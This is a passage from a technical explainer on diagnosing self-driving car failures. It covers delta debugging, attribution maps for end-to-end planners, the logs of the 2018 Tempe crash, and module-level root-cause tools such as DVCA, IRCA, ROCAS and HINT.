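| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 4 | 5 | No single road user produces it, but it survives without 1 |
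| 2, 7, 8 | 3 | 2 | It disappears without 7 but survives without 8 |
| 2, 7 | 2 | 0 | Neither alone produces it, so the search ends |

The search takes 16 runs, while testing every combination would take 256. Its result, the stopped vehicle and the van, is 1-minimal, meaning the failure disappears if the engineer removes either of them. A 1-minimal result is not always the smallest possible one, and a scene can have several. If a second van had also hidden the stopped vehicle, either van would have been enough to cause the failure, and the order of the deletions would have determined which one stayed in the result.

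For a scene this small, a simpler procedure would also work. The engineer removes one road user at a time and leaves it out if the failure still occurs, which takes only eight runs. Delta debugging is more useful when the input is long and only a small part of it matters. Valle and colleagues applied a version of it to lift traffic in office-sized buildings, where a single test contained 3,105 to 6,558 passengers.

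When reruns of the same scene give different results, each step needs several simulations. If the failure doesn't occur after the engineer deletes the cyclist, the cyclist may have been necessary for the failure, or the failure may have been absent from that run by chance. With ten reruns per step, the 16 steps require 160 simulations, or more than 13 hours at five minutes each.

The system may also fail in a different way once something is removed from the scene. If the car now hits the pedestrian, the engineer has found another failure, not a simpler version of the first. Valle and colleagues therefore sorted failures into clusters by their measured characteristics and counted only those in the same cluster as the original. They accepted a reduced test if the odds of the original failure were at most 1.68 times as high in the full test as in the reduced one and a statistical test found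 no difference in the characteristics of the failures.

For example, if the full test fails in 24 of 30 runs, its odds of failure are 24 to 6, or 4. A reduced test that fails in 22 of 30 runs has odds of 2.75. The ratio between them is about 1.45, which meets the condition on odds. If the reduced test fails in only 20 runs, its odds are 2 and the ratio is 2, which is too high. A reduced test can meet the other condition despite a real difference, because a statistical test on only a few failures may miss it.

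### When the other cars react

Deleting one road user can change what the others do. In the example, the oncoming lorry does not directly affect the self-driving car. But if the van's driver is waiting for the lorry to pass before moving over, deleting the lorry lets the van change lanes earlier. The stopped vehicle then comes into view sooner, the car brakes and the failure disappears. Delta debugging would therefore keep the lorry, even though it matters only through its effect on the van.

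The engineer can avoid this by making the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. But then they no longer react to the self-driving car either, so if it brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the car behind may hit it. Fixed paths are better for finding out what the driving system responded to, and reactive traffic is better for finding out whether the situation would have ended differently.

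Deleting a lorry from the scene also removes its shadow from the camera images and exposes the background behind it, and a network that takes in images may respond to either change. These changes would not directly affect a modular planner that receives only an object list, though they might affect perception. The smallest scene that reproduces an end-to-end network's failure may therefore include a vehicle that matters only for its shadow.

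### Shortening the run

The engineer can shorten the drive instead of removing road users. Valle and colleagues did this with a small wheeled robot whose network turns camera images into a forward speed and a turning speed. In their worked example, the robot leaves the track at the 17th of 20 recorded points. The algorithm discards everything after that point and restarts the robot halfway along, at point 9. The robot still fails, so the algorithm tries point 13, where the failure recurs, and then point 15, where it does not. It selects point 14.

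The method was tested on three simulated tracks with different numbers of reruns per check. With ten reruns, a search took about two hours on average, but on one track the shortened test reproduced the failure in only 56% of runs. With 30 reruns, it reproduced the failure in 100% of runs on that track and at least 93% on the others, but the search took three to seven hours. With 40 reruns, the search took much longer and the results were not consistently better.

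The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. During a long approach, random variation has more opportunities to put the robot on a different path, and starting the run later removes most of them. If a collision occurs in a third of runs, an engineer could therefore shorten the run first and then delete road users.

Starting the replay late is riskier for a network with a long memory, such as Tesla's. If the replay starts two seconds before the collision with an empty memory, the network may fail because its memory holds no frames of the van approaching, which is a different failure from the one on the road. To avoid this, the engineer would have to restore the saved memory or run the earlier frames through the network first.

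### Scoring parts of the camera images

Input attribution scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. Perturbation methods compute these scores by changing the input and running the network again. The simplest covers one patch of the image at a time with grey and measures how far the planned trajectory moves. RISE, a widely used method, covers many random patches at once and repeats this with many patterns. A region scores highly if the output tends to stay close to the original when that region is visible.

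Covering one region at a time can miss causes that stand in for each other. If two vans both hide the stopped vehicle, removing either leaves the failure in place, so both score zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by looking at every combination. Shaw and colleagues mention SHAP, a popular method based on them, as a way to find out which input contributed to a failure. The value of a road user *i* among *N* road users is

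φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*N* − |*S*| − 1)! / *N*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other road users, |*S*| is the number of road users in it, and *v* is 1 if the failure occurs with that set and 0 if it doesn't. This is the same as adding the road users to an empty scene one by one, in every possible order, and counting how often the failure first appears when *i* arrives.

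In the scene with one van, the failure appears once both the van and the stopped vehicle have been added. Each is the second of the two to be added in half of all orders, so each has a value of 1/2, and the other six road users have 0. With two vans, the stopped vehicle has a value of 2/3 and each van has 1/6. These values show that either van would have been enough to hide the vehicle, whereas delta debugging would have returned only one van.

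The number of combinations doubles with each additional element. Eight road users have 256 combinations, but an image with 100 regions has about 10³⁰, so in practice programs estimate Shapley values from a sample of the combinations.

A simulator can remove a van and draw the road behind it, but most attribution methods paint over that region of the image with a neutral value. The training data probably contains no roads with grey patches, so the trajectory may change because the patch is unfamiliar rather than because of what it covers.

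### Attribution for a planner with six cameras

Attribution methods mostly come from image classification, where the output is a single label. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, adapted them to end-to-end planners that take in images from six cameras and produce a trajectory. They divide all six images into small regions of similar colour and put them in one common set, *V*. For any selection of regions *S*, they compute two scores:

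sufficiency(*S*) = −‖ŷ(*S*) − ŷ‖

necessity(*S*) = ‖ŷ(*V* without *S*) − ŷ‖

Here ŷ is the trajectory the planner produces from the full images, ŷ(*S*) is the trajectory it produces when only the regions in *S* are visible, and the double bars stand for the distance between two trajectories. Sufficiency has a maximum of zero, and it is close to zero if the selected regions alone lead to nearly the same trajectory. Necessity is high if removing those regions changes the trajectory a lot.

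The total score is a weighted sum of the two. If a trajectory moves by 0.5 metres when only the road ahead is visible and by 3 metres when it is covered, the total with both weights set to 1 is −0.5 + 3 = 2.5. Yang and colleagues use both scores because either can be misleading alone. A patch of background may be sufficient without being necessary, and covering a region may disturb the planner even if the region contains little useful information.

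Testing every selection would take far too long, so the search first merges neighbouring regions into larger groups. It ranks the groups by picking the one with the highest score, then the one that adds most to the first, and so on. Within each group, it ranks the small regions in the same way while keeping all higher-ranked groups selected. Each region's attribution score is the amount it adds to the total, and the scores together form a map over the six images.

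Yang and colleagues then reduced each map to three numbers that describe how concentrated it is:

- Entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each pixel's share of the total attribution. It is low if a few pixels account for most of it.
- Spatial variance, the average squared distance of the attribution from its centre within each camera image. It is low if the attribution lies in one spot.
- The Gini coefficient across cameras, a measure of inequality. It is 0 if all six cameras have equal shares and about 0.83 if one camera has everything.

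They expected planners to be at greater risk when they depend on little visual evidence, which means low entropy, low variance and a high Gini coefficient. They tested this on three published planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, using the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. One measure of risk was trajectory error, the average distance between the planned trajectory and the one the human driver took. The other was whether the planned trajectory ran into a recorded object. The main results were:

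| | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with trajectory error | 0.310 | 0.299 | 0.307 |
| AUROC for collisions | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| AUROC for collisions, scenes not used for fitting | 0.763 | 0.782 | 0.779 |
| AUROC from number and layout of objects only | 0.611 | 0.552 | 0.635 |
| AUROC with RISE maps instead | 0.642 | 0.651 | 0.728 |
| Computing time per trajectory, in seconds | 268 | 1,270 | 174 |

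An AUROC of 0.77 means that a random planned trajectory with a collision has a higher risk score than a random one without a collision 77% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. The Spearman rank correlation of about 0.30 is weak and corresponds to about 9% of the variation in the ranking of trajectory errors.

### What an engineer could do with these numbers

The scores could help an engineer decide which recordings to look at first. Yang and colleagues tested how well the scores identify the 10% of trajectories with the largest errors. Among 1,000 trajectories, an engineer who looked at the 100 with the highest scores would find about 40 of the 100 worst, compared with 10 in a random selection. The engineer would also look at about 60 false alarms and miss about 60 of the worst trajectories.

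Simple measurements that don't require attribution sometimes predict failures as well as attribution statistics do. For UniAD, the car's current speed alone had a rank correlation of 0.399 with trajectory error, higher than the three attribution statistics together. Combining those statistics with speed and nine other simple measurements raised the correlation to 0.478, so the attribution maps did contain additional information. For BridgeAD, the ten simple measurements alone predicted collisions with an AUROC of 0.702. An engineer would probably start with these measurements, since computing a single UniAD map takes 21 minutes. Examining ten seconds of driving at half-second intervals would take about seven hours.

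All these results are open loop, and Yang and colleagues warn against reading the scores as proof of safety or a guarantee about any single case.

The map may be more useful than the statistics for investigating a single failure. If the car is heading for a stopped vehicle and the map has almost no attribution on that vehicle, the trajectory hardly depends on those pixels, which is a more specific finding than a high risk score. But the experiments tested how well a map's concentration predicts risk, not whether its highest-scoring regions contain the trigger of a failure.

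### Testing whether a map reflects the network

A map can look plausible even if it reflects little of how the network works. A person may accept a map with a bright spot on the vehicle ahead because a human driver would look there. Researchers therefore use tests that do not depend on human judgement.

The deletion test covers the regions from highest to lowest score and measures how quickly the output moves away from the original. The insertion test starts with covered images and uncovers the regions in the same order. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. On 1,000 nuScenes samples, Yang and colleagues compared their maps with those from RISE and from EAGLE, a slower method that searches all the small regions directly. For UniAD, the deletion scores were 0.340 for RISE, 0.153 for EAGLE and 0.154 for their own method, and the insertion scores were 0.735, 0.876 and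 0.776. For the other two planners, their method was closer to EAGLE than to RISE on both tests, at about a fifth of EAGLE's computing time.

RISE maps can therefore be considerably worse than the best available ones, and an engineer who relies on them may look in the wrong place. But the insertion and deletion tests favour methods like EAGLE and that of Yang and colleagues. These methods search for regions that preserve the trajectory when visible and change it when covered, and the tests measure almost the same thing, covering regions in the same way. Good scores show that the search worked, but not whether the planner would respond the same way if the vehicle were really absent from the road.

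A different check is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and compute the map again. If the map hardly changes, it depends mainly on the image, for example on its edges, rather than on what the network learned. Yang and colleagues do not report this check. A developer with access to the weights can run it fairly easily, and it makes sense to do so before using any attribution method on a new network.

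In a simulator, the engineer can also test a map directly. If the map highlights the van, the engineer can delete the van, change its colour or move it by a metre, and rerun the scene several times. The network then receives realistic images instead of ones with a grey patch, and the test includes the effects of the closed loop.

### From the trigger to the fault

Suppose all of these methods agree that the car fails to brake if, and only if, a van ahead changes lanes late and uncovers a stopped vehicle. The engineer can now describe the failure precisely and reproduce it in a short test. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) turns one failure into a family of tests. A language model proposes changes to the weather, the routes and the other road users, and fixed rules convert these into scenarios that should preserve the conflict that led to the collision. If the car also fails in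 the rain and with a lorry in place of the van, the trigger is probably the late appearance of the stopped vehicle and not some other detail of the original scene.

Cao and colleagues preserve what they call a "root-cause pattern", but in their example this is a conflict between the routes of two road users, which belongs to the set of things in the scene, *E*. The fault is in the set of system elements, *C*, and deleting things from *E* cannot identify it.

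In a modular stack, the same trigger could cause a failure because the perception module needs too many frames to confirm a new object, the prediction module predicts that the stopped vehicle will move off, or the planner brakes too gently. Once the trigger is known, tools such as ROCAS search the software for the cause. In an end-to-end network, the cause could be a lack of similar situations in the training data, an error in the image processing, or a learned shortcut, such as braking only when the brake lights of the vehicle ahead come on. An attribution map that shows nothing on the stopped vehicle would not distinguish between these causes, or even establish whether the network had failed to detect the vehicle or had detected it and planned as if it weren't there.

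## Finding the faulty module in a modular stack

In a modular stack, an engineer who knows the trigger can then look for the faulty module in the log, which contains each module's output. But reading the log is often not enough. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators had a detailed record of what the software had computed, but several different faults were still possible. Researchers have since built tools that replace individual outputs and rerun the drive to find out which ones contributed to the failure.

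### The logs of the Tempe crash

The crash is the one mentioned earlier, in which the car hit a woman pushing a bicycle. It happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, and the woman was crossing the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, published this timeline from the car's data:

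| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Reaction to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and the neighbouring lane | None |
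| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Audible alert and plan to slow down gradually |

The table rules out some explanations that would have seemed plausible to someone outside the car. The sensors detected the woman early enough, and the software logged no sensor failure. Wan and colleagues add that the control module was not at fault, because the car followed its planned trajectories.

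The log also shows how the software mispredicted the woman's path. To predict a path, the software combined an object's earlier positions with a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the earlier positions. It therefore treated the woman as stationary after each change, and as travelling along the neighbouring lane when her class stayed the same for a moment. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

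But the log is not enough to determine which module was at fault. Perception and prediction both made errors, and the planner then lost a second to a pause that Uber had added because it was worried about braking for false alarms. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Either steadier classification or a prediction module that handled changing classes might have been enough to save her.

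Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that this version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber had by then changed the prediction software to keep an object's earlier positions, and had removed the pause in braking. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* also mentions other changes in the new version. The rerun compared two complete versions of the software, so it can't show which change would have prevented the crash.

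### Replacing one module at a time

To separate such possibilities, an engineer has to correct one module and leave the others as they were. Wan and colleagues built a tool that does this in a simulator and called it DVCA, short for driving violation cause analysis. It replaces a module's output with an ideal substitute, the output that a faultless module would have produced:

- For perception, the simulator supplies the list of objects that are really there.
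- For prediction, it supplies the paths that the test scenario prescribes for the other road users.
- For localisation, it supplies the car's true position.
- For control, it moves the car exactly along the planned trajectory, without using steering or brake commands.

A correct forecast can replace the prediction module's output only because the other road users follow a script. If they reacted to the self-driving car, their paths would depend on what it did next, so no single forecast would be correct.

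Planning has no substitute. The simulator knows where every vehicle is, but not what the best response would be, and Wan and colleagues know of no planning algorithm that is guaranteed to find it in the time available. They add that anyone who had a perfect planner would have no need to debug the existing one. DVCA therefore tests planning by elimination:

1. It replaces the other modules with their ideal substitutes and reruns the scenario. If the car still breaks the rule, the fault is in planning.
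2. If the violation disappears, DVCA restores the original modules and replaces perception, prediction, control and localisation one at a time. It returns the first module whose replacement removes the violation.

Suppose a car hits a stopped vehicle because perception estimated the vehicle's speed at 12 metres per second. With all the substitutes in place, the car brakes in time, so the planner is not at fault. The car also brakes in time when the simulator replaces only the object list, so DVCA identifies perception as the faulty module.

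The elimination step can wrongly identify the planner as the faulty module. If a pedestrian steps out two metres in front of a fast car, no planner could prevent the collision, however good the other modules are. An engineer should therefore check whether the car could physically have avoided the collision before looking for a fault in the planning code.

The order in which modules are replaced can also affect the result. In Tempe, an ideal perception module would have classified the woman as a pedestrian throughout, so the software would have kept her earlier positions and might have predicted her path from them. An ideal prediction module would have predicted her path however she was classified. If either replacement alone would have prevented the crash, DVCA would identify perception as the faulty module because it tests perception first. But prediction might be the better module to repair,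 since it is probably easier to stop discarding an object's positions than to build a perception system that never changes a classification.

### Searching for the decisive message

After DVCA finds the module, there may still be hundreds of messages to examine. A module that runs ten times a second produces 1,200 in a two-minute test. Many may contain harmless errors, such as failing to detect a vehicle that was still far away. Wan and colleagues therefore look for the latest message at which switching to correct output would still have prevented the violation.

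The car in the Tempe crash was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds beforehand, travelling at about 20 metres per second. By a rough calculation, it needed about 42 metres to stop under the software's normal braking limits, and it had about 46 metres left at 2.5 seconds. At that moment, the software forecast that a bicycle would travel along the neighbouring lane. This was close to the last forecast that could have led to a normal stop if it had been correct.

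DVCA finds this message by binary search, which halves the remaining range with every rerun. Suppose that message 870 out of 1,200 is the decisive one. The search then goes as follows:

| Rerun | Correct output from message | Result | Decisive message lies in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | No collision | 600 to 1,199 |
| 2 | 900 | Collision | 600 to 899 |
| 3 | 750 | No collision | 750 to 899 |
| 4 | 825 | No collision | 825 to 899 |
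| 5 | 862 | No collision | 862 to 899 |
| 6 | 881 | Collision | 862 to 880 |
| 7 | 871 | Collision | 862 to 870 |
| 8 | 866 | No collision | 866 to 870 |
| 9 | 868 | No collision | 868 to 870 |
| 10 | 869 | No collision | 869 to 870 |
| 11 | 870 | No collision | 870 |

A binary search through 1,200 messages needs at most eleven reruns, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. Checking the messages one by one could take over a thousand. The binary search relies on the assumption that switching to correct output earlier never makes things worse. This is usually plausible, but in a closed loop an earlier correction can change when the car reaches the junction and create a new conflict.

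Message 870 of one run doesn't correspond exactly to message 870 of the next, because the timing and the car's position vary slightly. DVCA therefore groups messages by the state of the car when the module produced them. It divides position, speed and acceleration by fixed units, rounds the results down, and treats messages with the same values as equivalent. In an example from Wan and colleagues, the car is at (3, 1) metres in one run and at (3.1, 1.05) in another, with the same speed and acceleration. With a unit of 0.2 metres, both positions become (15, 5), so DVCA groups the two messages. The module probably received similar input in both cases and would make the same mistake.

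Grouping doesn't help if the failure is intermittent. In the search above, the collision has to recur in reruns 2, 6 and 7. If it occurs in only 90% of runs, the chance that it recurs in all three is 0.9³, or about 73%. In the other 27% of searches, at least one of these reruns avoids the collision by chance and sends the search in the wrong direction. Wan and colleagues suggest repeating runs and combining the results, but did not do so in their tests.

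The planning module also needs a different method. A planner that has waited too long has no safe trajectory left, so its later trajectories may be bad only because of an earlier one. DVCA therefore checks the planned trajectories in order and returns the first that breaks a rule, such as the speed limit or the minimum distance to other vehicles. This requires no further simulation.

### Tests on Apollo

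Wan and colleagues tested DVCA on Apollo 7.0. They searched 9,711 accepted code changes for fixes to driving violations and reproduced six of the bugs. They added two bugs found with an earlier testing tool, PlanFuzz. DVCA identified the right module and a message affected by the bug in all eight cases.

Seven of the eight bugs were in planning and one was in perception. A tool that always answered "planning" would have found the right module in seven cases, so this test says little about the other modules. Wan and colleagues also inserted errors into the messages of every module, which gave them 39 more cases:

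| Module | Cases | Right module | Right message | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 17 | 100% | 100% | 17.2 |
| Prediction | 5 | 100% | 100% | 15.1 |
| Planning | 11 | 100% | 100% | 2.7 |
| Control | 5 | 100% | 80% | 20.3 |
| Localisation | 1 | 100% | 100% | 19.6 |

The 80% for control comes from a single miss, in which the message DVCA returned was less than a second away from a faulty one. Wan and colleagues suspect that random variation caused the miss, because some of the car's states in the original drive did not occur in the rerun. They estimate that an experienced researcher needs half a day to a day to understand one failed drive by hand. Ten reruns per step would increase the time from 20 minutes to more than three hours, but that would still be quicker.

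Inserted errors are probably easier to find than real ones. Wan and colleagues put each error directly into a module's output, which is what an ideal substitute corrects, and chose errors that caused a collision. A real fault may affect several fields of a message, occur intermittently, and cause a violation only in combination with something else.

One of the PlanFuzz bugs shows how an engineer can use a single decisive message to narrow the search for faulty code. Apollo stopped for two obstacles that were entirely outside its lane. DVCA identified one faulty execution of the planner, and PlanFuzz supplied a similar execution without a violation. Tarantula became useful again when Wan and colleagues used it to score the code on these two executions instead of whole drives. Of about 400,000 lines, 53 had run only in the faulty execution. These included the check for whether the car has enough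 room to pass, which used a fixed safety margin.

### When more than one module is at fault

DVCA assumes that only one module is responsible. Wan and colleagues defend this by noting that Waymo's cars could drive 18,000 miles between disengagements (occasions when a human takes over). If a bug appears less than once every 18,000 miles, they argue, two independent bugs will hardly ever cause the same violation. But faults need not be independent. Heavy rain can hide a vehicle from the cameras and lengthen the braking distance at the same time. Software under development also has far more bugs than software already on the road.

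Two simultaneous faults can mislead DVCA in different ways. Suppose perception misses a stopped vehicle and control brakes much too weakly, and either fault alone would cause a collision. If the simulator replaces perception, the planner plans to brake, but the car doesn't slow down enough. If it replaces control, the car precisely follows a trajectory into the vehicle. No single replacement prevents the collision, so DVCA identifies neither fault.

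Now suppose that both faults are mild. Perception detects the vehicle half a second late, and control brakes slightly too weakly. Neither fault alone would have caused the collision, so replacing either module prevents it. DVCA returns only perception, and the engineer may never look at control.

In *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues address the case in which each fault is enough to cause a failure by itself. Their tool, IRCA, works inside the perception system of Autoware, another open-source driving stack. That system has about ten smaller modules that detect objects in camera and lidar data, merge the results and track the objects over time. IRCA checks each module's output for missing objects, objects that don't exist, wrong classes and wrong measurements such as position. It then replaces suspicious outputs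 with correct ones, in various combinations, until the final error disappears. To save time, it uses the connections between modules to rule out whole branches.

IRCA achieved an average F1 score of 95.39% on real faults from Autoware's records. This score combines the share of flagged modules that were faulty with the share of faulty modules that the tool found. IRCA also found 89.83% of inserted faults. It does not handle faults that cause a failure only in combination. Wang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such faults could exist but found none among the reported Autoware bugs. Their absence may partly reflect how people report bugs, since a developer who finds one sufficient repair has little reason to look for a second fault.

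### Changing the scene, the settings or nothing at all

Other tools avoid replacing messages. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, search for a setting that would have prevented the accident. Apollo has more than 1,100 settings, such as the distance it keeps from obstacles, and a simulator takes too long to try them all. ROCAS therefore narrows down the search in four steps:

1. It rebuilds the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions.
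2. It changes the scene as little as possible until the accident no longer happens. It may recolour a lorry, move a car or change the weather, and it gives priority to objects that are close to the car and in front of it.
3. It compares the messages of the accident with those of the accident-free run and looks for the module whose output diverges first.
4. It changes only the settings of that module, again as little as possible, until the original accident disappears.

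For the comparison in step 3, ROCAS scores the difference between each pair of messages from 0 to 1. If two planning messages contain the same lane but three of their four trajectory points differ, the score is (0 + 3/4)/2, or 0.375. A difference of a millimetre counts as much as one of ten metres, so even two runs of the same scene score above zero. ROCAS therefore looks for sudden jumps in the score. It follows these jumps backwards from control through the modules that supplied its input, and keeps a link between two modules only if the earlier one diverged at most three seconds before the later one.

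This is one way to handle errors that spread downstream. If a wrong forecast leads to a wrong trajectory, both messages diverge, but the forecast diverges first. The order is only a clue, though. A module with no fault may still change its output because the scene in step 2 is different.

In step 4, the car must also drive almost exactly as it did before the accident, because otherwise a setting that kept the car parked would count as a solution. Feng and colleagues studied 144 accidents of 12 types, but 116 of them belong to three types, all involving Apollo and slow, turning or crossing vehicles. ROCAS also can't find a bug that no setting affects, such as a wrong formula.

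MoDitector, for which Wang and colleagues built the module oracles described earlier, generates failures that are easy to diagnose, rather than diagnosing a given failure. It varies the weather and the paths of other vehicles until it finds a scenario in which the car fails and only one chosen module makes errors. In tests on the Pylot stack, it found about 217 such scenarios, compared with 79 for the best existing method.

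An engineer can use these scenarios to improve a particular module, but many failures, like the 237 mentioned earlier, can't be attributed to a single module. One module may still have caused such a failure, since many errors are harmless. Replacing the modules' outputs one at a time could show which errors mattered in the failures that MoDitector has to leave out.

A fifth tool, ACAV, works from the recording of an accident. Zheng and colleagues describe it as a method that infers the events leading up to a collision, and found that it copes less well with other failures, such as breaking a traffic rule or not reaching the destination. The tools compare as follows:

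| Tool | What it reads | What it changes | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVCA | The result of each rerun and the planned trajectories | Module outputs | One module is at fault |
| IRCA | Outputs inside the perception system | Those outputs | Each fault is sufficient by itself |
| ROCAS | Messages from a failed and a successful run | The scene, then the settings | Some setting would have prevented the accident |
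| MoDitector | All module outputs and the true state of the scene | The scene | A module that errs alone caused the failure |
| ACAV | The recording of an accident | Nothing | The failure is a collision |

Most of these tools depend on a simulator, so they can't diagnose a failure that doesn't recur in simulation. IRCA can also take correct outputs from logs recorded on a real vehicle, but someone has to make sure those logs are correct.

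### From the module to the code

Engineers who know which module is faulty still have a lot of code to search. Apollo's prediction module has more than 29,000 lines, and Zheng and colleagues use one of its old bugs as an example. A car failed to overtake a nearly stationary vehicle, although there was enough room, because the prediction module wrongly forecast that the vehicle would get in the way. A filter meant to discard forecasts of nearby vehicles changing lanes was missing a condition, so it also discarded forecasts of vehicles staying in their lane. A later step then had to choose from the remaining forecasts.

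Zheng and colleagues' tool, HINT, tries to find the faulty function from a recording of such a failure, without rerunning the drive. In its first phase, it finds the part of the recording where the car broke a rule and draws the traffic from above. A language model describes the scene, proposes modules that might be responsible, and chooses prepared checks to test each one against the recorded messages. It then has to classify an abnormal output as the source of the failure, the consequence of an earlier error, a reasonable reaction to one, or irrelevant.

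In its second phase, HINT works out which tasks the module carried out in that situation. For each task, one part of the tool reads only the documentation and describes what the code should do, while another reads only the code and describes what it does. Both descriptions cover the task's goal, the conditions under which it applies, its safety limits and its assumptions. HINT scores each task by how far they disagree:

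*S* = *p*₀ + (*V* − *p*₀) × *R*g × *R*c

Here *V* is the size of the worst disagreement, *R*g is the reliability of the documentation, *R*c is the share of the relevant code that the tool read, and *p*₀ is 1 divided by the number of tasks. With 20 tasks, *p*₀ is 0.05. If one task has a disagreement of 0.9, *R*g is 0.8 and *R*c is 0.9, the task's score is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.72, or about 0.66. If poor documentation lowers *R*g to 0.3, the score falls to about 0.28. HINT discards tasks that score below 0.3, so it would miss this fault despite having detected the disagreement.

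Zheng and colleagues compared HINT with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 63 inserted faults and nine real Apollo bugs. Both had the failure record, the documentation and the code. The table gives the share of cases in which the faulty class (a unit of code that groups related functions) or the faulty function was among the top results:

| | Claude Code | Claude Code with HINT's checks | HINT |
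|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted faults, class in top five | 28.6% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| Inserted faults, function in top ten | 25.4% | 63.5% | 81.0% |
| Real bugs, class ranked first | 33.3% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Real bugs, class in top five | 55.6% | 44.4% | 77.8% |
| Real bugs, function in top ten | 55.6% | 55.6% | 77.8% |

HINT succeeded on seven of the nine real bugs (77.8%) and Claude Code on five (55.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. With only nine cases, HINT's true success rate could be anywhere between about 40% and 97%. Its advantage on inserted faults was measured on more cases, but some of those faults, such as a reversed condition, are simpler than many real bugs. Both tools also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old, and a newer model could change the comparison in either direction.

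HINT does not need simulation, so it is useful for a failure on the road that nobody can reproduce. But it replaces the causal test with a language model's judgement about which explanation fits best. An engineer who has both a recording and a working simulation could use HINT to identify a likely module and then check the result by swapping in an ideal substitute for that module. Like DVCA, HINT assumes that one module is mainly responsible. Zheng and colleagues did not test it on perception faults, and they describe end-to-end networks as a different setting.

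### When the faulty module is a neural network

The second phase of HINT needs code that expresses what a module is meant to do, but many modules contain neural networks, whose code doesn't express this. One accident type in the ROCAS study illustrates the problem. A car driven by LAV, a research system that won a driving competition in the CARLA simulator in 2021, stopped without warning in the middle of a roundabout, where another vehicle could have hit it from behind.

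ROCAS found that the car kept going if the simulator removed a red lorry ahead. It then traced the stop to LAV's braking threshold. A neural network in LAV uses images from a telephoto camera to estimate the probability that the car needs to brake, and the car brakes if this exceeds 0.1. The output is normally close to zero without a red light, but it was around 0.2 with the lorry in view. When Feng and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.5, the car drove through the roundabout.

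They call the limit of 0.1 a misconfiguration, but one could equally say that the limit was cautious and the network was wrong about the lorry. Raising the limit to 0.5 prevents this accident without correcting the network's output, and the car would then also ignore a real red light to which the network gave a probability of 0.4.

Feng and colleagues explain that the lorry, seen from this angle, shares features with a red traffic light. That is plausible, and an engineer could test it without examining the network's internals by changing the lorry's colour in the simulator. However, the explanation comes from people looking at the image, not from anything ROCAS found inside the network. The lorry's colour, shape or position in the image could each have raised the output, and the training data might have contained too few red lorries or too many red lights of a similar size.

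IRCA reaches the same limit when it traces a missing vehicle to the network that detects objects in camera images. In both cases, the engineer has narrowed a two-minute drive to one image, one wrong output and the known correct value for it. Wan and colleagues suggest retraining the module on such images and their correct values, which might remove the error without anyone finding out what in the network caused it.

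## Using the intermediate outputs of an end-to-end network

When a car driven by an end-to-end network hits a stopped vehicle, the engineer may still be able to read the network's intermediate outputs, such as detected objects, a map, predicted motion or a sentence of reasoning. The object list would show whether the network reported the vehicle, but the list may have had little effect on the trajectory.

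### Readable messages and learned codes

A modular stack is a chain of functions. In a simplified version without localisation and control, it looks like this:

*o* = *P*(*x*), *f* = *F*(*o*), *τ* = *L*(*o*, *f*)

Here *x* is the sensor data, *o* the object list, *f* the forecast and *τ* the trajectory. The modules *P*, *F* and *L* perform perception, prediction and planning. An ideal substitute for perception replaces *o* with the correct list *o*\* and leaves the rest of the chain unchanged.

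An end-to-end network with the same stages looks similar on paper:

*h*₁ = *G*₁(*x*), *h*₂ = *G*₂(*h*₁), *τ* = *G*₃(*h*₁, *h*₂)

*ô* = *D*₁(*h*₁), *f̂* = *D*₂(*h*₂)

The values *h*₁ and *h*₂ are learned codes, like the embeddings in Waymo's design. The decoders *D*₁ and *D*₂ are extra layers that turn the codes into a readable object list *ô* and a readable forecast *f̂*. The engineer can still compare *ô* with the true list *o*\*. But the planning layers *G*₃ take *h*₁ as input, so the engineer cannot insert *o*\* directly. The engineer would need a code that decodes to *o*\*, and there are usually many such codes. They can differ in any information the decoder ignores, some of which the planner may use.

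Joint training makes this worse. The network in *Perception in Plan*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), is typical. Training reduces a weighted sum of four errors: one for the map, one for the boxes around other vehicles, and two for the plan. As in pure imitation learning, the codes themselves have no target.

Suppose the first stage represents the distance to a stopped vehicle as 0.9 times its true value, so 60 metres becomes 54. The planning layers and the decoder both learn to divide by 0.9. The car brakes correctly, the object list shows 60 metres, and all the errors are zero. If an engineer mistakes the 54 for an error and changes it to 60, the planning layers act as if the vehicle were almost 67 metres away, and the car brakes too late.

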